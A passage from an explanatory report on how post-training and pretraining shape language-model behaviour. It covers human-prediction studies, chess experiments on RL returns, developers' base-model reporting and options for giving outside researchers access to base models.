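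Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These are the averages for instruction-tuned models in successive Qwen generations:

| Generation | Average d |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Even the largest of these gaps is small. If the scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread, a d of 0.16 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model was worse than one from the base model about 55% of the time. But a study of only Qwen2 would have found almost no effect, so a result from one generation may not hold for the next.

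The base models improved across generations, so the gap could have widened without post-trained models getting worse at predicting people. The trend comes from one developer's models, and both the pretraining data and the post-training changed over time. A factorial design that applies old and new post-training recipes to the same base models would show whether the newer recipes widened the gap.

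The test format may favor base models because it asks them to continue a document. Binz and colleagues used plain transcripts for every model, and using the chat template made the instruction-tuned models' predictions worse, especially for Qwen3. They also checked whether post-training had only made the models too confident. If so, a model's most probable answer should match the person's as often as before. It matched less often on experiments with a fixed set of choices, so overconfidence can't be the only cause. Post-training may still have made the models worse at continuing transcripts in general.

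Training on suitable data can reverse the effect. Centaur, a model tuned on transcripts from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks outside its training data (a difference of 0.28 in Cohen's d). The finding therefore applies to the post-training that developers currently use for assistants, and not necessarily to all post-training.

The Qwen2.5-72B base model was the best predictor overall. Its average score was 1.557, which means it typically gave a person's response a probability of about 21%. Alibaba had not released base models of that size or larger for its latest generations, so nobody outside the company could check how wide the gap had become in the largest new models.

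### Pretraining and the returns to RL

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to measure how the effect of RL depends on pretraining. Chess let them control all the training data and train many models with little compute. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, with each move written as four tokens. They then used SFT to train the models on generated reasoning made up of possible continuations. Finally, they ran RL on puzzles, giving a reward only if every move in the solution was correct. The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

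Shen and colleagues fitted the puzzle scores with the formula

score = f(L) + g(N, D) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts held-out games. N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute spent on RL, and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

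Models with a lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after RL, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the reference amount. Pretraining and RL also interact, since the gain from additional RL compute tended to rise with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84).

Suppose one checkpoint gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute and another, with longer pretraining, gains 8. If the second starts 10 points ahead, it will be 16 points ahead after a hundredfold increase. An experiment with little RL would then understate how much the difference in pretraining matters after more RL.

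On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Raising the SFT model's probabilities to a fixed power, as in power sampling, reproduced the RL model's choices only moderately well. This supports a middle position in the debate over whether RL only sharpens a model, since RL had that effect on average but not uniformly.

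Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with math text and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Across 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, they again found that longer pretraining led to higher scores and faster improvement during RL.

Applying this relationship to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. The chess experiments used at most about 10²⁰ operations for RL, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the estimated pretraining compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Shen and colleagues also found that the relationship broke down when strong models approached the top score on easy puzzles, and they describe it as a local trend. The relationship predicts success at tasks with right answers, and it's unclear whether a similar one exists for sycophancy or refusal, where RL could push the behavior in either direction.

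### What developers publish about their own base models

Developers' published tests of base models mainly cover ability. DeepSeek compared three of its base models on 24 tests of knowledge, language, coding, math and long documents, under the same internal settings. V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2% on a set of short factual questions, compared with 28.3% for the previous V3.2 base model. On GSM8K, a math test, V4-Pro's base model scored 92.6% and V3.2's scored 91.1%. These results help compare pretraining runs, but they don't measure refusal or sycophancy, and comparing base models alone can't show what post-training added. Because the V4 base weights are public, other researchers can run the missing tests themselves.

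Results from private models are harder to check. OpenAI's midtraining experiment included behavioral tests, but outsiders would need access to its internal models to try other prompts or judges. The early dispute over sycophancy had the same problem, because nostalgebraist couldn't test Anthropic's models with a different prompt.

Outsiders also can't search a private corpus for assistant transcripts, confirm when instruction data entered training, or learn which checkpoints a developer tested but didn't report. Without this information, a base-model score may be accurate but still be weak evidence about where a behavior came from.

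### Options for wider access

Different experiments need different kinds of access:

| Access | Experiments it allows |
|---|---|
| Sampled replies from the base model | Matched prompts, rates of rare conduct |
| Token probabilities | Sycophancy measurements, prediction of human responses |
| Base weights | Probes, steering, tuning with small or altered datasets |
| Checkpoints between stages | Locating the stage at which a behavior changes |
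| Training data and code | Searching for contamination, retraining without selected data |

Releasing base weights supports the widest range of independent work short of releasing the training data. Arcee gives this as a reason for publishing TrueBase, but warns in the model card that the model is not aligned for safety and may behave unpredictably. Competitors could post-train the weights into their own products, and malicious users would not need to remove any refusals. The safety objection is weaker when the developer has already released the post-trained weights, since users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

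A developer could instead let approved researchers query a base model without downloading it. If the model's token probabilities were returned along with its text, researchers could run Binz and colleagues' test on a private model. Query access protects the weights better, but the developer chooses who gets access and can withdraw it. Researchers would also need a fixed version of the model so that others could repeat their experiments later.

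A developer can evaluate its own model after each training stage without giving outsiders access. It already has the checkpoints, and running the same prompts on each one costs far less than a new pretraining run. However, the developer would choose the tests and could omit unfavorable results. Agreeing on the tests in advance and publishing the prompts, raw replies and number of excluded replies would make selective reporting harder. The developer should also report base-model results in more than one prompt format.

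Third-party testers working on the developer's systems could choose their own prompts and check the training records without removing the weights or data. They could confirm, for example, that a checkpoint labeled "base" came before SFT and find out what midtraining it had. To be independent, they would need enough time, access to the relevant checkpoints and permission to publish unfavorable findings. Other researchers would still have to trust the testers' account, because they couldn't repeat the tests.

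Estimating the effect of a frontier model's pretraining data requires a second base model, which none of these options provides. Instead of training a second model at full size, a developer could train pairs of smaller models, one with the data in question and one without, and apply its current post-training recipe to both. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show whether the effect grows, shrinks or changes direction.
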